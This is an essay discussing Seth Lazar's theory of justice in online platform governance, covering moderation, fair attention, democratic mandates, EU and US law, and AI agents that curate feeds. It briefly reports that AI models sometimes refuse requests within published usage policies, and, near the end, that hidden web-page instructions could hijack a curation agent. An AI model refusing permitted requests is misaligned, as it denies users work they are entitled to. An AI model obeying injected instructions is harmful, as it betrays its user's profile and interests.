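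Lazar thinks someone who has built an audience while following the rules has a legitimate interest in keeping it. People also have a claim to take part in platforms that are important to their civic publics. He therefore concludes that a platform should suspend or ban people only in response to serious harm to communicative interests, and only to prevent more of it.

### Harms that nobody causes alone

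Many online harms involve no single act serious enough for a ban. Lazar uses two thought experiments, inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit, to distinguish two ways such harms can arise.

In the first, a man is in a tank that will fill with water and drown him if a switch flips. A thousand people each have a button that offers them some reward and has an independent 0.001 chance of flipping the switch. If they all press, the chance that he dies is:

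1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So he has about a 63% chance of drowning, but if any one person had not pressed, that chance would have been less than 0.04 percentage points lower. Lazar calls this a stochastic harm. Online radicalisation can work the same way. Each post is very unlikely to radicalise a given reader, but with enough posts and readers, someone will probably be radicalised.

In the second case, each button adds one litre of water, and the man drowns if the tank holds more than 700 litres. If all thousand people press, he drowns, and he would still drown if any one of them refrained, because 999 litres is still too much. At least 300 people would have to hold back to save him. Lazar calls this a collective harm. His online example is the "likes" on a post that insults someone. Each like is trivial, but together they suggest widespread contempt.

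Banning one contributor would be out of proportion to what that person did and would barely reduce the harm. Lazar compares the platform to the tank, because it combines the separate acts. He thinks platforms should have policies on both kinds of harm and enforce them by making the posts less visible, so that fewer of them combine. The platform's responsibility for combining the acts justifies this, so the platform doesn't need to prove that any speaker is guilty.

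Reducing visibility would work differently in the two cases. Halving the number of button presses lowers the stochastic risk from 63% to 39%, and smaller cuts also help. But reducing the water from 1,000 litres to 750 does not help the man in the second tank. Although a pile-on is unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, the victim may still feel that everyone is against them if a platform hides only a few of the insults.

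The first tank is an awkward analogy for conduct that should be treated leniently, because someone who knowingly takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a man for a small reward does something seriously wrong. Lazar stipulates that the online contributions he has in mind are too minor to punish. This is plausible for a person who likes a post without knowing what others are doing, but much less plausible for an influencer who knows that some followers will harass whoever the next post is about.

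People may not realise that a platform has hidden their posts. The Blog of the APA's *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025) discusses the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that people subject to power have a right to an explanation, so that they can follow the rules and challenge mistakes. Lazar doubts that minor contributors have a strong claim to due process, but he favours telling them what the platform did and why, and increasing the penalties if they continue, because they may then come to accept the norm. He concedes that the notices could backfire. If Vredenburgh is right, the platform owes people an explanation even if it doesn't improve their behaviour.

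### Fair shares of attention

Attention is very unequally distributed. Brown cites an analysis of Twitter in which the top 20% of users had more than 96% of all followers and received 93% of retweets. Lazar thinks this inequality comes partly from users' choices and speakers' talent, and partly from systems that give more attention to people who already have it. He adds that many platforms direct a disproportionate share of attention to white men.

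Lazar proposes separate principles for speakers and audiences, both adapted from Rawls. For speakers, he compares the chance to reach an audience with the chance to get a job. Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Lazar thinks this principle works quite well for attention. Some people will have larger audiences than others, but morally irrelevant characteristics such as race should not determine who does.

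For audiences, Lazar first aims to satisfy people's communicative interests as far as possible. He then prioritizes structurally disadvantaged groups, whose members should not be served worse because of their position in society. This is partly because existing disadvantage calls for redress, and partly because communication will otherwise tend to make it worse. He doesn't defend this principle at length, but he insists that some such principle is necessary.

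Lazar applies the same ideas to the burden that blocking harassers puts on victims. He calls it doubly unjust because victims often belong to disadvantaged groups, so he wants platforms to enforce the rules themselves. But platforms can penalize the wrong people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minorities whose posts calling out racism were mistaken for hate speech. A fair division of the burdens would have to count these mistakes as well as the time people spend blocking abusers.

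### Is there a right to be listened to?

Lazar argues that everyone has a right to be listened to, at least at first and by some appropriate audience, though they can forfeit it by what they go on to say. Cohen and Fung, by contrast, defend a right to a fair opportunity for expression, but say that it "is not a right to have others listen". Lazar argues that people have a right to take part in the civic publics that concern them, which must include an opportunity to reach an audience there. He adds that treating people as equals means that at least some of us must not ignore them without cause.

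Lazar thinks listeners have something like an imperfect duty. They must pay attention to some people but can choose whom and when, so no speaker can insist that a particular person listen. If everyone chooses to listen to the same few celebrities, other speakers go unheard, although no particular listener has wronged them.

Yeo (2023), in *The Individual Goods of Attention and How to Distribute Them*, suggests a way to reduce the conflict by distinguishing the attention people can give from the attention they receive. Yeo applies a libertarian rule to the first and, to the second, a rule that combines having enough with getting what one deserves. If we adopt this distinction, Cohen and Fung are right that nobody can claim another person's attention, but Lazar can still say that platforms, which decide what to show people, owe every speaker a reasonable chance of being noticed.

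### When fairness to speakers and audiences conflicts

Rawls gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Lazar sees no reason to rank speakers' opportunities above audiences' interests in this way and would allow trade-offs between them. If less equal opportunities for speakers would serve audiences much better, he thinks we should consider them.

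Suppose a platform has a majority group and a structurally disadvantaged minority, whose speakers are equally able and equally keen to be heard. It has to choose between two feeds, and all the numbers here are invented:

| | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|
| Majority speaker's chance of an audience | 25% | 20% |
| Minority speaker's chance of an audience | 15% | 20% |
| Benefit to each majority audience member | 9 | 9 |
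| Benefit to each minority audience member | 8 | 6 |

Perhaps feed C gives newcomers an equal chance by showing less of a few established outlets that the minority audience relies on. The majority has plenty of alternatives. Fairness to speakers then favours C, because equally able people have equal chances, but fairness to audiences favours B, because the disadvantaged minority gets 8 instead of 6 and nobody in the majority loses anything.

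We could say that the two-point loss matters more than the ten-point gap in speakers' chances, but Lazar's theory has no rule for comparing them.

Miller (2021), in *Amplified Speech*, argues that increasing a speaker's audience brings diminishing returns for the speaker's autonomy, because people don't need very large audiences to form and pursue their own plans. Mass reach therefore has to be justified by what audiences gain. This suggests giving every speaker a modest audience first, then distributing the remaining attention for the benefit of audiences.

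Brown replies that political influence is different because it is competitive. A few hundred readers would be plenty for someone who writes about gardening, but they give a political speaker little influence if an opponent has a million. So the platform might choose B for most subjects and C for politics. But it would then have to separate political posts from the rest, and Lazar doubts that anyone can easily divide public communication this way.

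### Can we measure talent apart from the platform?

Fair equality of opportunity requires us to compare people of equal talent, which is difficult because platforms affect what counts as talent. Someone who is very good at making ten-second videos may be bad at writing long essays, so a change of format can change how able they are to attract attention. Brown defines talent by whether prospective audiences would want to attend to a speaker, and says that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to establish when unequal reach is unfair.

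Past success is a poor guide because exposure also affects how hard people work. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models creators whose effort depends on the rewards a platform offers them. In the model, exposure jumps from zero to a substantial amount once a creator is good enough to be included, so two people of nearly equal ability could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If only one of them has a reason to keep working, that person may well look much more talented a year later.

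Audits can measure who gets attention, but they have trouble explaining why. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares algorithmic with chronological feeds and checks whether the algorithm favours authors with many followers. This can show that a platform favours large accounts, but not whether they grew through talent or because the platform had promoted them earlier.

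In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) show how easily an audit can mislead. They collected 556,946 hourly observations of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. When they treated each observation as independent, they found an apparently overwhelming difference in reach between the sides. The difference disappeared when they compared accounts, the units they had sampled. They also note that distinguishing the algorithm's effects from audience behavior would require the platform's own logs.

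Even with perfect logs, a company could not identify a talent that exists independently of its platform. It could show posts by unknown speakers to random samples of interested users and ask whether they were glad to have seen the posts. That would be fairer than counting followers, but it would still measure success in one format with an audience whose tastes the platform had helped to form.

Lazar's principle can be applied without measuring talent, because it also forbids platforms from letting morally irrelevant characteristics determine who is heard. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* describes women who said their posts reached more people after they hid their gender or presented themselves as men. Some had also reworded their posts, so their experiences don't show which change affected their reach. Researchers could publish identical posts under different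 names and compare their reach. Any consistent difference would be evidence of unfairness, regardless of the writer's talent.

Brown offers a different way to avoid measuring talent, which is to guarantee everyone some exposure. On a hypothetical platform, each verified user would get 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week. Brown accepts that this would promote some people whose lack of an audience is not unfair, but thinks the burden on other users is modest because they can scroll past the posts.

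That depends on how many people take up the offer. Every guaranteed view means a post has to appear in somebody's feed. If a tenth of users posted ten times a week, the average user would have to receive 500 guaranteed posts a week, or about 71 a day. If every user did, the figure would be 5,000 a week. Brown hopes the guarantee will encourage more people to take part, but the more people do, the smaller the guarantee would have to be.

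## Who may govern online communication, and how

Lazar imagines an advanced AI system that runs the whole digital public sphere. It monitors all public communication, promotes people's communicative interests, distributes the benefits and burdens fairly and protects everyone's rights. It uses its power for the right ends, but he thinks we would still have to ask what gives it the right to rule.

Lazar thinks that many of the questions the AI would settle, such as which posts serve people's interests, have no answer that anyone could establish objectively, though the example seems to depend on the AI being able to find the correct answer to every one. Such questions "can only be decided", so it matters who decides them. An AI, a wise company or a wise government that settles one is picking among several defensible answers on behalf of people who might have picked another.

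### Why users' consent is not enough

Lazar thinks a platform gains some authority over its users if its rules are reasonable and users freely agree to them when they join. But he gives three reasons why this agreement doesn't give the platform enough authority to govern.

Lazar gives three reasons why users' consent is not enough to justify how a platform governs. The first is that communication needs a common network. Once most people are on it, anyone who refuses the terms cuts herself off without creating an alternative. Lazar points to how important X has remained despite everything its owner has done to drive people away. The second is that platforms harm outsiders. Someone who has never had an account can still be the target of a harassment campaign, and other people's consent doesn't justify that. The third is collective self-determination. If users' consent were enough, a company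 and some of its users could set the terms of a shared life for everyone else.

The argument about outsiders supports less than Lazar needs. A factory's neighbours have not consented to its smoke, but we respond by limiting the smoke, not by asking who authorised the factory to choose its products. Only the third reason explains why the public should have a say in what a feed promotes even when the feed harms nobody. That reason is persuasive for a platform most of a country uses, but much less so for a chess forum.

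### Why neither companies nor states should rule alone

Lazar doubts that companies whose business depends on tracking people and keeping them online could ever serve communicative justice. He also thinks companies have a poor record of enforcing public rules. In copyright disputes, for example, platforms favour copyright holders over other users to minimise their own legal liability. But platforms can't leave all governing to consumers, because no individual can decide which network everyone uses or what everyone notices.

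Lazar calls democratic authorisation the "gold standard", but he doesn't want democratic governments to run platforms. Private platforms can protect people from authoritarian governments, and he worries that they will do this less well if they routinely take orders from states. Platforms also operate across national borders. When the European Union regulates a platform, the company may change its practices worldwide to save money, so people who had no vote on the rules have to live under them. Above all, states are the most powerful agents in the world, and a public sphere under their control could not hold them to account. Lazar still wants the law to punish the most serious abuses.

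### A mandate from democratic governments

Lazar proposes that platforms govern online communication with authority from democratic governments. Governments would set out a broad account of communicative justice and make platforms responsible for achieving it, but would stay well out of day-to-day decisions. This mandate would also bar platforms from using their power to promote other values.

Lazar considers two kinds of body that could carry out the mandate. States could create independent public platforms, the way Britain funds the BBC, and give them general directives and some oversight. Or they could rely on private companies and change what is profitable for them. Lazar finds the second option more promising because private companies already have the users and tend to be better at entertaining people. He would impose massive fines for failure, but thinks ending the companies' reliance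 on surveillance and engagement matters more. He compares engagement-based feeds to fossil fuels, which are profitable only because other people bear much of the cost.

Lazar suspects that society would lose little from this change, since advertising targeted at individuals is arguably not much more effective than advertising matched to the content on the page. Even if he is right, platforms that match advertising to content still earn more when people stay longer, so ending surveillance would not by itself stop them from pursuing engagement.

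The division between a broad mandate and daily decisions is also hard to maintain. Suppose a parliament tells platforms to reduce deception. If it says nothing more, each company decides what counts as deceptive, and so holds much of the power that needed authorising. If parliament lists the deceptive claims, politicians make that decision. A court or an independent regulator could interpret the mandate, but Lazar says little about who would settle disputes over its meaning.

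Some people would prefer users to govern platforms directly through new forms of online democracy. Lazar thinks this is worth pursuing, but he worries that most people don't want to be so involved, and that companies would stage "participation theatre" while keeping control of the agenda.

No adequate mandate exists yet. Lazar allows that, until one does, a company may have provisional authority if no better alternative exists and the company is competent, aims at communicative justice and helps to bring about proper regulation. This concession seems to cover the imagined AI too. If it existed today, it would be more competent than any company, so it could govern provisionally as long as it worked towards democratic control.

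### The Digital Services Act

Lazar describes his proposal as broadly consistent with the intent of the European Union's Digital Services Act. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, the strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The companies that run them must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that arise from the services' design and use, including harm to civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer at least one recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling users. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

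Like Lazar's mandate, the Act sets general duties and leaves companies to work out how to meet them. But its duty to reduce risks is closer to the "whac-a-mole" strategy than to a positive ideal. An executive body enforces the Act, which is also a problem for Lazar because he wants governments kept at a distance.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued the first penalty under the Act, fining X €120 million almost two years after opening proceedings, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission found three breaches. X sold its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. Its advertisement archive was not transparent enough, and it failed to give researchers access to public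 data. These are mainly failures of openness and have little to do with what a feed promotes, so the decision enforces Lazar's demands about how platforms govern but does not address his views about what they should aim for.

The Commission came closer to the second question when it examined TikTok's main feed. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this effect as harmful. This objection to how the system distributes attention would apply even if every video in the feed were lawful.

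The case against X also illustrates the problem of borders. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with its transparency and data access duties, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). But X also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X. A Commission spokesperson called it the EU's "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). A mandate from European voters can justify rules for Europe, but it gives the EU no authority over how Americans talk to each other on the same platform.

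### Can platforms appeal to their own free expression?

Lazar rejects the defence that a company's feed is its own speech and that no government may therefore tell it what to promote. He argues that anyone who governs other people, and shapes the power they have over one another, cannot treat the principles of that government as mere self-expression in which the state has no say.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. In a narrow decision, all nine justices agreed to set aside both lower-court rulings and send the cases back, because neither court had properly considered the full range of activities the laws might cover.

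Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also included guidance for the lower courts. She wrote that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it applies its own content standards to select and order posts in a feed such as Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. Texas could not interfere with those choices just to produce what it considered a better balance of views. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, considered everything beyond the narrow decision non-binding.

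The court did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional, or how the laws would apply to services such as private messaging. The majority also expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards set by the platform.

This is awkward for Lazar, because a feed that a company designs to promote communicative justice would apply the company's own standards and so seems to have a strong claim to protection, while a feed that simply follows people's clicks, which he likes much less, may have a weaker one. An American law specifying which goods platforms must promote would probably face the same objection as the Texas law. Rules about collecting data might be easier to defend, because they change what is profitable without requiring platforms to favour particular posts.

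A constitution may protect a company from the government even when the company treats its users unjustly, so Lazar can accept Kagan's account of the law while denying that it settles what platforms owe people. An act can also both express a view and govern people. An employer who hires only men may be expressing a view about women, but he is also deciding who gets a job, and we can hold him responsible for that decision. Lazar's reply is weaker for a small religious forum, whose members may have joined because it favours one outlook. But he also says that states must oblige platforms to govern better as well as authorise them to do so, and whether the United States can impose that obligation depends on the law.

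### Fair procedures before, during and after a decision

Lazar's remaining test is procedural. He sets standards for three stages, and applies them to a platform's technology as well as its written policies.

| | Written policies | Architecture and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Publish the rules and the source of the authority behind them, so that people can comment | Explain design choices and what the alternatives were |
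| During | Apply the rules openly and consistently | Monitor effects on the whole community as well as on individuals |
| After | Hear appeals against bans and suspensions, and audit decisions in bulk | Open data, models and algorithms to scrutiny, and hold the company to account for bad choices |

The first row is easier to satisfy for written policies than for technology. Platforms used to invent rules as they went along. Pressure from regulators, journalists and scholars has improved this, although Lazar thinks X has got worse since 2022. His example of the difficulty with technology is ChatGPT. In 2024 he wrote that OpenAI's rules for "aligning" its models in practice govern the models' users. OpenAI publishes usage policies, but its models sometimes refuse requests that comply with them, so users can't learn from the policies what they may do. Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission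 added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, which brings it under the Act's duties on audits and on explaining algorithms to regulators.

Scholars of procedure have concentrated on appeals. Some critics dismiss these as "accountability theatre" because they deal with single cases on platforms that make enormous numbers of decisions. Lazar agrees that a systemic view is necessary, but he wants to keep appeals for bans and suspensions, where people have a lot to lose.

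Appeals can miss unequal protection between groups. Suppose two groups each report 1,000 equally serious insults, and the platform removes 600 of those aimed at one group and 400 of those aimed at the other. If every case is borderline, each refusal to remove an insult may be defensible, and every appeal could fail. Only someone who compares the totals will notice that the platform protects one group better. Appeals can miss stochastic and collective harms for the same reason, since no single post reveals the pattern.

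This wider view matters even more for curation than for moderation, because only a small share of posts are ever candidates for moderation, while architecture and ranking affect them all. Lazar compares judging a feed from one user's position to judging a whole labour market from one worker's. Outsiders can't see beyond that position without data, so X's failure to give researchers access matters more than it may appear.

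### Middleware and the sum of individual choices

If nobody can be trusted to run everyone's feed, people could choose their own through middleware, which consists of third-party recommender systems that users can plug into an existing platform. One user might choose a newspaper's feed and another a church's, so no single company would control what everybody sees.

Lazar is sceptical of middleware because it changes the recommender system but leaves the rest of the platform as it was. More importantly, he thinks online problems come partly from choices that are best for each person but together leave everyone worse off. Recommender systems should therefore select content that would best serve justice in the user's community, as well as content the user would find most relevant. He has similar doubts about relying on competition law.

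Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and following news about the council costs each of them 1 unit of enjoyment. Each person who follows it makes the council slightly more careful, which is worth 0.005 units to every resident. If everyone follows the news, each resident gets:

1,000 × 0.005 − 1 = 4

If one resident switches to a more entertaining feed, she gets 999 × 0.005 = 4.995, so she is better off. The same is true for everyone else. But if they all switch, they all get 0.

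The numbers are invented, and some residents would follow the council news out of public spirit, but the example shows why more choice could leave everyone worse off even if each person chooses carefully. It doesn't show that a central feed would do better. A company that earns money from engagement has its own reasons to drop the council news, and Lazar has not yet identified anyone who could be trusted to govern the feed and keep the news in it.

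Middleware has made little progress for a more practical reason. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) explain that recommender systems learn from records of how huge numbers of users behave, and platforms refuse to share those records. The companies cite both competition and data-protection law.

### Agents that ask people what they want

Lazar is much more hopeful about language model agents. Such an agent would ask a user what she wants to see, search websites and social media for it, and explain its choices. If she disliked a post, it could ask why. If she was about to send an angry reply, it could remind her of her plans. Lazar calls these agents "Attention Guardians" in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024).

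The agent judges a post by its content, so it doesn't need records of how millions of people reacted. That would remove the main obstacle to middleware and a major reason for surveillance. Lazar and colleagues describe four components: a record of the user's preferences and relevant social values, which she can inspect and correct; a record of what she has already seen; a way of finding candidate posts; and a model that reasons about which to show. They distinguish agents that control this whole process from simpler systems in which a language model only labels or scores posts.

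Jahanbakhsh's team built a simpler system that re-ranked Twitter feeds by personal values. Participants had more trouble recognising feeds that combined several values, and an agent would have to combine a great many. Asking the agent for its reasons would help, though Lazar and colleagues concede that a model's stated reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They also warn that hidden instructions in a web page could hijack an agent that holds a detailed profile of its user.

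Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish "platform agents", which serve the companies that run them, from "agent advocates", which serve their users. A platform agent could know someone as well as a close friend does, and influence both what she reads and how she hears about it. They expect agents to be platform agents by default, because the big platforms already have the users, data and money. To avoid this, they call for public access to computing power and independent models, common technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out rivals.

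Even a perfectly loyal agent has the problem that made Lazar doubt middleware. In the town above, an agent that served only its user would leave out the council news, and so would everybody else's. Lazar and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people can tell an agent about considered preferences and social values that their clicks don't reveal. A resident may say that she wants to be a good citizen even when it is dull. But even after careful reflection, she still has an incentive to let others do the work, and an agent can't impose civic duties on an unwilling user if it acts "exclusively" in that user's interests, as Kapoor and colleagues propose.

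Collective attention raises a similar conflict. It was one of Lazar's reasons for rejecting chronological feeds, yet he and his colleagues welcome the prospect that personal agents would weaken central control over attention. If everyone has a different feed, some people may miss a scandal, and those who see it may not know that others have seen it too. Lazar and his colleagues consider the worry that agents would make social media less sociable, and reply that designers can choose when to bring people together directly.

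The most promising answer is Lazar's brief suggestion that agents could coordinate. A resident might tell her agent to show her the council news as long as most of her neighbours' agents do the same. If enough people gave that instruction, each would have a reason to keep it in place, because dropping the news could end the arrangement. Ordinary middleware could in principle do this too, but it is much easier with an agent that can discuss such conditions with its user. Somebody would still have to write the rules for this coordination, and a user who disliked them might again have to choose between accepting them and losing touch with everyone else.
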